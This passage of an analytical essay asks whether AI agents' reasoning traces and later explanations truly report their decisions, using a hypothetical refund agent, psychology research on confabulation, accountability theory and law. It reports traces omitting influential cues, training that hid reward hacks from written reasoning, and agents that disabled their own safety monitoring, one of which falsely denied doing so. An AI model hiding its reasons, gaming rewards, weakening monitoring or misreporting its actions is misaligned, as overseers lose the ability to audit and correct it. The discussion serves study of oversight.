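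Traces that didn't mention the cue still helped determine the answer. Replacing such a trace with an ellipsis often changed the answer, in more than 20% of cases in many settings and 60% in one. Further evidence came from Pearl's natural indirect effect, which here measures the part of the cue's influence on the answer that passes through the trace. For the professor cue, this effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces never mentioned the professor.

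Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the cue. With *n* runs that followed the cue, of which *c* mentioned it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For Google's Gemma-3-4B and the professor cue, it rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. They take the rise as evidence that the model's reasoning reflects the cue even when a particular trace omits it. But the formula rises with *k* whenever any trace mentions the cue. A model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its traces would also reach about 89% with 16 attempts. More telling is that the figure barely rose for cues in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, which the small models almost never mentioned however often they tried. And the refund log holds one trace, so it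 is no help to the manager that the agent might have mentioned the threat in another.

One weakness of the study is that the language model used to judge whether traces mentioned the cue had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. The findings held when the ellipsis test was repeated on traces that contained none of the cue's words.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared traces for 100 questions with and without a cue. Adding the cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer, but the traces stayed about as long. In those cases, the traces left out the cue's influence and gave reasons that had little effect on the answer.

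In the current version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but maintain that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a faithful trace must be complete. Barez and colleagues ask a trace to report only the critical causes, not every computation. A cue that flips an answer looks critical, but it may not be the main cause. If a model was almost evenly split between B and C, a slight nudge could flip its answer to C, and the reasons in the trace might still account for most of its support for C.

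The finding that traces carry a cue's influence without mentioning the cue is not reassuring for the manager. If the threat worked through the trace in this way, the agent would pass an editing test even though its log didn't mention the threat.

### Reasoning that models no longer need to write down

Copying a professor's answer takes so little reasoning that even a weak model can do it without writing any down. Harder tasks used to require written reasoning. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied how this is changing by measuring how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they control what their written reasoning shows.

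The ability to reason without writing improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(each token | the tokens before it))

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. The first stage of training basically aims to lower perplexity, so developers improve silent reasoning without trying to. Some changes to the network's design also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could both increase control over the written reasoning.

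Wang and colleagues call the two measures imperfect proxies, but they expect traces to become less informative as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures. Tests also show that traces are revealing less, according to UK AISI and to OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*.

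A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down, so none of this shows that a particular trace omits anything. But the ability does affect what a trace could omit. A weak agent might silently give in to a threat, while a stronger one could also silently compare the cost of the refund with the harm a bad review would do. Even a model that needs written reasoning to reach an answer may leave something out of the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on such tasks in four Qwen and Gemma models.

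Training can also teach a model to leave things out. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts. During the run, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that went unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model wrote less about hacking even though more of its solutions showed signs of it. In a comparable run without that pressure, the amount it wrote about hacking stayed roughly constant. A shop that penalised its agent for writing about threats could therefore see fewer threats mentioned in its logs while the agent gave just as many refunds to people who make them.

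### How complete a causal account has to be

No human explanation lists every cause. Davidson's man who says "I wanted some light" leaves out his belief that the switch works, which is harmless because the listener can infer it. The refund also depended on the payment system being online, but the manager would gain nothing from reading that in the log.

People also misreport their reasons, but Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a stricter standard. First, in critical fields, investigators can check people's accounts against documents and other direct evidence, while users often accept a model's trace unchecked. Second, training can separate what a model computes from what it writes, which does not normally happen to people. Third, it is acceptable to inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be wrong with a person's thoughts. The third reason is of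 little help to the many companies that rent a model whose provider withholds even the raw trace. The second is stronger, given what happened in Google's experimental run.

One way to measure completeness is to check the argument for gaps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores a trace's "coverage", meaning whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output, so that a person can follow it. Coverage helps identify models that leave out steps, but it would not catch the omission in the refund case. The defect, the date and the 30-day rule are enough to justify the refund, so the trace could score well without mentioning the threat. The paper distinguishes coverage from faithfulness.

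A stricter measure is whether the trace helps a reader predict what the model would do in related cases. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses this measure and also tests whether traces reveal a biasing influence. Training models to write shorter traces mostly made their answers harder to predict, but the models still acknowledged biasing factors about as often as before.

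Omitting the threat also matters because it misleads readers about what the agent will do in other cases, whereas omitting the payment system does not mislead them. A reader who sees "defect reported, within 30 days" will expect the agent to pay a polite customer with the same defect, but in the shop's reruns it did so only 31 times in 100. How much the log must include depends on which cases the reader wants to compare. If the manager asks why this customer got £1,200 when one whose goods were sound did not, the defect may be a good enough answer. If the manager asks why a polite customer with the same defect got nothing, the log doesn't explain the difference, because everything it mentions was true of both customers.

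## Explanations given after the act

The morning after the refund, the manager asks the agent why it paid, and it replies that the customer had reported a defect within 30 days. This explanation came too late to cause the payment, but it may still be true, as when a doctor correctly explains why she changed a prescription last week. It is true if the agent paid because of the defect and the date. But the agent could be right by luck, so the manager also needs to know whether it had any access to the process it is describing.

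The agent could read its earlier reasoning, if that is still in its input, and repeat it. It could also work out from the complaint and the policy what a sensible agent would have been responding to. Anyone with the file could do either. The agent has an advantage over other readers only if it can draw on the internal activity that produced the payment.

The design of language models allows for this. As a model writes each new token, it can use both the earlier tokens and the results it computed while processing them. If software feeds the same text to the same model the next day, the model will repeat those calculations almost exactly, which is more precise than a person's return to yesterday's state of mind. But if the shop has switched to a newer model, or kept only a summary of the reasoning, the system that answers the manager is guessing about a decision it did not make.

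Whether models use this access is a question for experiment. Psychologists have been asking a similar question about people since the 1970s.

### The stockings experiment

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their best-known study, they showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani) reports that the pairs, from left to right, received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Similarly, the models that favoured option B in the hint experiments did not mention position in their explanations.

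People also cited influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted that it would have much the same effect as its readers reported.

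Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by consulting a theory about what would plausibly cause them. Such explanations are correct when the real cause happens to be obvious. If the agent works this way, it will cite the defect whenever there is one, whether or not the threat made it pay.

The main criticism is that the shoppers may have been right. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop Smith and Miller's 1978 argument. The shoppers usually examined the stockings from left to right. If they preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before, they would end up with the last pair, on the right. They would then be choosing on quality, and position would matter only because it determined the order. Similarly, if someone views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, Thursday is not their reason for choosing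 it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that introspection is about the decision process itself, which sceptics confuse with the causes of that process.

On this reading, quality was the shoppers' motivating reason and position was only an explanatory one. The shoppers would then not have misreported their reasons, but this would not help a shopkeeper predict which pair the next customer will pick. The manager has the same problem, because he or she needs to know how the agent will treat the next threat.

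The position effect is also less reliable than its fame suggests. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) found it in only one spatial arrangement. Nakajima and colleagues review other studies in which people favoured the middle, or the right only when they were in a hurry. In an earlier experiment of Nakajima's, a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led people to pick items with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of items from the far right, and those using their left took 63% from the far left. The hand people use may therefore explain some of these results better than the order in which they look at the items.

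Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect to avoid looking silly, and that other factors might have mattered more to their choices. They did not claim that people could never report their mental processes accurately.

### Choice blindness

The stockings experiment shows that position affected the group, but not which shoppers it affected. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving false explanations. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then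 asked why they had chosen it.

People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting later reports. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they had really chosen. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, so these could not have been reasons for the original choice. Psychologists call a sincere but false explanation like this confabulation. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph the person was now holding. Some memory of the original reason could therefore survive the swap.

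Later studies reproduced the effect with other materials and in other places. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall (2010) swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a study conducted in Singapore, found an immediate detection rate of 16.9% for faces. Participants also came to prefer the faces they had been led to think they had chosen, although the change lasted minutes, not days. Giving an explanation may therefore affect the next choice.

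The largest doubt is whether people fail to notice the swaps or just don't mention them. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues ran the experiment on a computer, without card tricks, and afterwards asked people to identify the swapped trials (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025). Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach likewise counted both immediate and later reports of swaps (*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, 2018).

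| Study | Material | Swaps reported at once | Reported then or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces, with a card trick | 13% | At most 26% |
| Sagana and colleagues | Identification decisions | 18.9% | 60.9% |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Colour photographs | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Black-and-white faces | 59.8% | 71.7% |

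In the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues, only 10 of the 41 participants reported the first swap when it happened, but 31 identified it afterwards. Participants' pupils widened after swaps they did not report, which suggests surprise. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, nine later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. By then the researchers had told participants about the swaps, which may have made it easier to claim they had noticed. But participants picked out the right trials with few false alarms, so hindsight is unlikely to explain most of the result.

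Social pressure also affects whether people report a swap. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, staged a computer error and had an actor fix it either confidently or ineptly. On the next swap, 44% of people who had seen the inept fix reported the mismatch, compared with 11% of those who had seen the confident one. People also detect more swaps when an expert helps them describe their choice, 80% in Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues' *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013). But politeness can't fully explain why people miss swaps, because Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, found that people still missed them when told to look for them.

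The findings of Grassi and colleagues make people look less ignorant of their own choices, but they don't make people's explanations more trustworthy. Of the ten participants who stayed silent, eight said they had given reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen. They gave reasons because the experimenter had asked for them. A manager who asks an agent "why did you approve this?" makes the same kind of request.

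### What people can report accurately

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people often know why they chose something. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes for each option, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights for each person. The average correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

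Nisbett and Wilson had argued that an accurate report could still be an inference. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer, whom they paid for guessing the weights correctly. The people who had made the choices did better, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, so they must have known something that the observers could not get from the record.

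These conditions were favourable, because the attributes were in plain view and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. A threat that nobody lists as a possible influence is more like the position of the stockings. Even so, the results count against the idea that people's explanations are always guesses. Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's accounts of why they do things, but they accepted that people know their current sensations and plans better than observers do, as *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out.

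### What models can report about themselves

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports the clearest case of a model giving a false explanation, the addition mentioned in the last section. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 95 for 36 + 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but its explanation was that it had carried the 1.

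People explain addition with the schoolbook method, and Claude learned to explain it from text that people wrote. It learned to do addition separately, as training adjusted its network to produce correct answers. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. The schoolbook account does show that 95 is correct, so it justifies the answer, but it is a false description of how Claude reached it.

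Other experiments suggest that models have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added a pattern of activity representing some concept to a Claude model's network and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing. The model could not have inferred the concept from the conversation, which contained no clue to it.

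Another of Lindsey's tests resembles choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model normally said the word was a mistake. When he also added the activity for "bread" at an earlier point in the network's processing, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. It therefore seems to have checked the word against its earlier activity, which is a real form of access, even though the reasons it gave were confabulated.

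Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inserted concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model usually denied the insertions, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection. When they gave it accurate information about how introspection in such models might work, its sensitivity to the insertions rose from under 1% to nearly 40%, with few extra false alarms. Like Grassi's participants, the model could hold information that its answer left out, so a denial is weak evidence that the information is missing.

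Noticing an inserted concept is still much simpler than explaining a decision. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to the refund case. They trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices, such as which flat or loan to take, using randomly generated weights that the models could not guess from what people usually care about. The models could report the weights fairly accurately, and further training improved their reports, even for some kinds of choice that the training did not cover. But these reports described general preferences, and the refund agent might correctly report that it usually gives great weight to defects and still be wrong about why it paid this customer.

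In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such self-knowledge. They asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Morris and colleagues made the same comparison between choosers and observers, but in this study the chooser had no advantage.

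The shop could run this comparison itself by giving the refund file to a second model, asking both models whether a polite customer with the same defect would have been paid, and checking their answers against reruns. If the agent did no better than the second model, the manager would learn from its explanation only what a careful reader of the file could have worked out.

### An agent that denied what it had done

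In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had disclosed two cases of agents taking routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be benign over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

In this denial, OpenAI's agent misreported what it had done, which is a different error from Claude's false account of how it had reached a correct sum. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could not say why they had picked the stockings on the right, but they knew which pair they had picked. Limited access to one's own reasons is therefore not enough to explain the agent's denial.

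The agent may have been concealing its action, it may have produced the answer an innocent agent would normally give, or it may no longer have had the relevant part of the record in its input. These possibilities have very different implications for safety, and the denial does not show which is correct. Over-persistence might explain why an agent removed an obstacle to its task, but it less obviously explains why the agent denied doing so. Asking the agent again would only produce another after-the-fact explanation, but an action log can at least establish that the denial was false.

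### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

If people confabulate too, it may seem unfair to expect more from machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue along these lines in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They point out that human decisions are often opaque, yet we accept justifications in terms of people's beliefs and aims. Using Dennett's intentional stance, they conclude that explanations of automated decisions should take the same form and need not describe a system's internal workings. On this view, "Defect reported, within 30 days" would be the right sort of explanation.

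Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations justify a higher standard of transparency for algorithms. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims may not be enough when people need to understand how a system works, for example in automated transport.

Evidence about humans supports Zerilli and colleagues less than it once seemed to. Morris and colleagues found that people can often report what influenced their choices, and do so better than well-informed observers. Holding models to the human standard would therefore mean expecting them to have some access to the process behind their decisions. Claude's account of addition would not meet that standard, even if it sounds reasonable.

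Listeners can also infer more of what is missing from a person's explanation than from a model's. Kuehberger and colleagues found that people could predict the position bias when they had enough information to imagine the situation. We can often guess what moved another person because we would respond similarly. But nobody would discover how Claude adds by imagining doing the sum. This supports Günther and Kasirzadeh, at least when a reader uses an explanation to predict what a system will do next.

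Zerilli and colleagues' argument is stronger when the question is whether a decision was justified, since the defect and the date are the right things to cite whether a clerk or an agent approved the refund. But neither a clerk's account nor an agent's is enough to show whether the threat affected the decision. Nisbett and Wilson checked the shoppers' explanations by comparing them with their choices.

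## The log as a justification

The two facts in the refund entry justify the payment under the shop's policy, even if the agent paid because of the threat. But a good justification may not be enough to hold anyone to account for the decision.

### What accountability involves

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor, whose conduct is in question, and a forum. The forum must be a specific person or institution, such as a superior, a journalist, a court or an audit office. AI researchers have since taken up this definition.

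The actor must be obliged to explain and justify the conduct, either formally, as when a court summons an official, or informally, as at a press conference. The forum must be able to ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and it can then pass judgement. Finally, it must be possible for the actor to face consequences, which range from fines to bad publicity, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

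Even a complete log is therefore not enough for accountability. If the auditors can read the refund entry but nobody has to answer their questions about it, the shop is transparent, which Bovens distinguishes from being accountable. The agent is also a poor candidate for the role of actor, since it has nothing to lose.

### Judging the explanation alone

*Follow the Norm* gets around this by treating the model as a "proxy actor". Its argument runs roughly as follows.

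1. An actor is accountable when it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can judge it.
2. The forum cannot observe what went on inside the actor, so it judges the explanation on offer.
3. For the purposes of an audit, a model can stand in for the actor, although it is not a legal person and bears no moral guilt.
4. A forum can therefore judge a model's rationale as an account of its conduct, even if the model wrote it after the event.

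The paper cites Bovens for premise 2, but his forum also judges the conduct itself and may challenge the information it receives. *Introduction*, a chapter on accountability as an interaction, approvingly quotes Olsen, who counts "establishing facts and assigning causality" as part of the process. A forum that doubts an explanation can read emails, call witnesses or, with an AI agent, order reruns. Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form, that a forum can sometimes assess an explanation on its merits without knowing whether it is sincere.

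The paper's experiment tests a different claim, that rationales reveal the norms a model has picked up. The researchers gave three open models extra training on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, from a dataset that draws on Reddit forums. One version of each model was trained on the original human-written rules, and another on contrasting rules generated by GPT-5 mini. The models then faced 100 dilemmas. In half of them, a personal assistant discovers that its user is hiding something from a partner, such as an addiction. In the rest, an administrative system finds that an unqualified person got a post through favouritism. The model had to either conceal or reveal what it knew, and give a reason. Two researchers sorted a sample of 180 rationales per model without knowing which version had produced them.

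For the unmodified version of Meta's LLaMA, 40% of rationales cited rules or professional limits and another 40% cited moral principles. After training on the contrasting rules, 85% cited self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. After the same training, about 65% of Pixtral's rationales cited self-interest, while about 70% of Qwen's still gave moral reasons. Instructions had an equally large effect. With a norm-breaking prompt, 85% of the unmodified LLaMA's rationales cited self-interest. With a prompt about honesty and fairness, every rationale from all three LLaMA versions cited moral principles. Each LLaMA percentage comes from only about 20 rationales.

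These results are good evidence that training and instructions shape the reasons a model gives. But with the honesty prompt in place, an auditor who had only the rationales could not have told from this sorting which LLaMA had learned to break the rules. The paper is also inconsistent about which choice was right. It treats keeping the secret as the safe option when describing the dilemmas, but treats concealment as the harm in its discussion.

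In a larger test of 1,819 items, 63.4% of the norm-breaking LLaMA's answers were wrong by the dataset's standards but consistent with its stated rule. The researchers point out that people find it harder to contest a clear, coherent justification of a harmful act than a muddled one, which gives a forum reason to look beyond the explanation.

### Answering for an agent

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) places the duty to explain on the person who deploys the agent. In its example, the head of a research group has an agent that manages her correspondence. Over time the agent declines so many meetings that one student loses her supervision. The head of the group is *answerable*, meaning that the student can demand that she give the reasons that justify her conduct.

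She can be answerable for the pattern without being to blame for it. She may justify it by showing that her other commitments rightly came first, or excuse it by admitting that her instructions should have singled out supervision but arguing that she could not reasonably have known this. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. She could also reply that the agent did not cause the harm, or that preventing it was not part of her role. If she can give none of these answers, she can still apologise.

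The student still has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed up. Likewise, the shop could not use the model provider's encryption of the reasoning trace as a reason to turn a customer away.

Baum and colleagues also hold that answerability is strict, meaning that it does not depend on fault. David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against it, and that they had no such chance if the harm was unforeseeable. Kiener replies that they had an earlier chance, when they could have taken precautions against harms of that type. On this view, someone has to answer even when an agent does something unexpected. But a person who took every reasonable precaution may have little to offer beyond a description of them.

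The shop mainly has to justify how it instructed and supervised its agent. "Defect reported, within 30 days" may show that one customer was entitled to a refund, but it does not explain why the shop let an agent that responds to threats handle complaints. If the shop gave clear instructions and the model failed to follow them, the provider has to answer too. Baum and colleagues regard both parties as fully answerable here, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

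### Discovering a conclusion and justifying it

The best support for auditing a rationale without asking where it came from is a distinction the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He separated the "context of discovery", in which someone arrives at an idea, from the "context of justification", in which they defend it to others. For example, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan credited a goddess with some of his formulas. Other mathematicians accept those formulas because they can prove them, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it.

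Richard Wasserstrom applied the distinction to judges in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). An American judge, Joseph Hutcheson, had admitted in 1929 that he waited for a hunch and then looked for law to support it. Some of the legal realists, who studied how courts really behave, concluded that judges' written opinions were misleading. Wasserstrom replied that they had confused how a judge reaches a decision with whether the decision is justified. He imagined a scientist who draws the formula for a vaccine out of a hat. If the vaccine then passed its tests, the way the formula was chosen would be no reason to reject it. Similarly, in an opinion a judge sets out grounds that the losing party and a higher court can examine, and the opinion need not record how the judge arrived at the decision.

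On this view, even a confabulated explanation, such as Claude's schoolbook account of its addition, can be a sound justification.

Most justifications are weaker than proofs, however. Everything a proof depends on is on the page, and no further fact can undo it. The case for the refund could fail if the customer's photographs showed that the customer had dropped the product. The defect and the date would still be correct, but they would no longer justify paying. An agent that had already decided to pay and only wanted support for that decision would have no reason to look at the photographs. So unless the auditor can check the whole file, it matters whether the agent chose its reasons by weighing the evidence or by defending a conclusion. Wasserstrom's vaccine avoids this problem because other people can run the tests.

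### Late reasons and contrived reasons

American courts make stricter demands of government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, relying on what it took to be settled legal principles about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the order. The Commission also cited its experience of such reorganisations in defence of the order, but the Court would not consider this because the Commission had not relied on it when making the decision. The Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and won in 1947.

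*Chenery* concerns when an agency gave its reasons, but a court may also ask whether they were genuine, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said at the time that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court accepted that an official could reasonably have decided to add the question. But internal documents showed that Ross had wanted it since early in his time in office, and that his staff had gone looking for another department to request it. Five justices concluded that the official reason seemed contrived, and the Court sent the decision back.

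Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a court may not reject an official's stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones. The Court rejected the voting-rights reason because it did not match what Ross and his staff had done. In dissent, Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

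Neither case binds a shop, but both suggest how to assess its log. A declared reason that the agent records with the refund would meet the *Chenery* requirement. The explanation it gives the manager the next morning would not, unless it accurately reports the earlier grounds. The census case requires comparing the stated reason with other evidence. The shop's reruns showed that the defect made a large difference to whether the agent paid, so it was not a contrived reason. The agent looks more like an official with a second, unstated reason, and Roberts would not have overturned a decision on that ground alone.

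### When the origin matters

In *Chenery*, the Court would not accept late reasons, even good ones, because the treatment of the managers' shares was a question of policy, which Congress had left to the Commission. A court that supplied better reasons would have been making the Commission's decision for it. By contrast, the Court said it would uphold a lower court's correct result even if that court had given the wrong grounds, because judges can settle a question of law for themselves.

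So the origin of a justification matters when a forum relies on someone else's judgement. The 30-day rule requires no judgement, and an auditor with the order records can reapply it. Suppose the policy also allowed goodwill payments of up to £200 where the circumstances deserved one. Several amounts would then be acceptable, and the auditor could not show that £150 was correct by recalculating it. The auditor would want to know whether the agent had considered the customer's circumstances, and a good reason that someone wrote later would be no evidence that it had.

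Even where a decision leaves no room for judgement, the origin of a rationale matters if a rule forbids certain reasons, as in discrimination cases where an employer's stated reason may be a pretext. It also matters when the forum has to take facts on trust, because the author may have left some out. A duty to give reasons restrains decision-makers only if they can fail to meet it. If any plausible reason is accepted, the shop has no incentive to find out why its agent pays.

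### What European law asks for

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman, identified as CK in court papers, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

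The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". People must be able to tell which of their data the company used and how. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* explains that if the company considers some of this a trade secret, it must give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judgment adds that handing over a complex formula is not enough, but telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

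The word "actually" excludes a justification that merely could have supported the decision. The agent refuses the polite customer, whose product has the same defect. If the shop replied that the claim did not meet the policy, it would be describing a rule the agent had not followed, and the customer would waste effort contesting it. Following the Court's suggestion about different data would amount to reporting the result of a rerun, which is that the shop would probably have paid if the message had contained a threat. The shop can't learn this from a stored rationale that never mentions threats.

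This right covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. CK's case involved a small monthly sum, so the refusal of a £1,200 refund might qualify if EU law protected the customer.

The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions people make with the help of AI. *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision from the deployer, the organisation using the system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services, but ordinary shop refunds are not an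 obvious fit. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

An explanation of the system's role has to be accurate about causes, at least in outline. If staff approve whatever an agent recommends, a deployer misdescribes the agent's role by calling it merely advisory. The phrase "main elements of the decision" is more ambiguous, because it could mean the grounds that support the decision or the factors that produced it. The Court's reading of the GDPR favours the second meaning, though the ruling concerned a different law.

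The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. A company could argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. A person seeking an explanation could answer that the Annex III list already exists and that lawmakers chose not to postpone the right to an explanation. Until a court or regulator settles the point, it is unclear how useful Article 86 is before December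 2027.

### Whose reasons are they?

Both European rights are claims against an organisation. The agent wrote "Defect reported, within 30 days", but the shop has to explain the refund and decide whether to use the agent's words as its own.

The logged reasons were in one respect the shop's from the start, because the shop wrote the policy that makes defects and dates grounds for a refund. An agent that cites those grounds is applying the shop's reasons to a case. This does not hold for considerations the agent introduced itself. If it had written that the customer might leave a bad review, that would not have been the shop's reason unless someone with authority had accepted it.

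The shop can also adopt a reason afterwards. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an agency with an inadequate explanation can either explain more fully the grounds it had at the time or decide again and give new reasons. The manager has much the same choice. If she checks the order and lets the payment stand because of the defect, the defect becomes the shop's reason for not reversing it, but that does not make it the agent's reason for paying the day before. The log should therefore record her decision as a separate entry, with her name, the time and what she checked.

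The shop does not adopt a rationale as its own just by storing it, and approving hundreds in an afternoon is only slightly closer to adopting them. Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which records and inspections satisfy a regulator without changing what a system does. But if the shop sends the agent's explanation to a customer as its reply, it adopts that explanation, whether or not anyone checked it.

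Agents' explanations may also draw attention away from the companies behind the agents. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that a system that seems to give reasons will also seem to have acted on them. People may then see it as more capable and more intentional, and blame it instead of its designers. Explanations can also shift responsibility to the people a decision affects. A customer told that a request failed because it came on day 31 may seem to have controlled the outcome, despite having no say in the rule or how the agent applies it. Companies could exploit both effects, since they choose what explanations contain.

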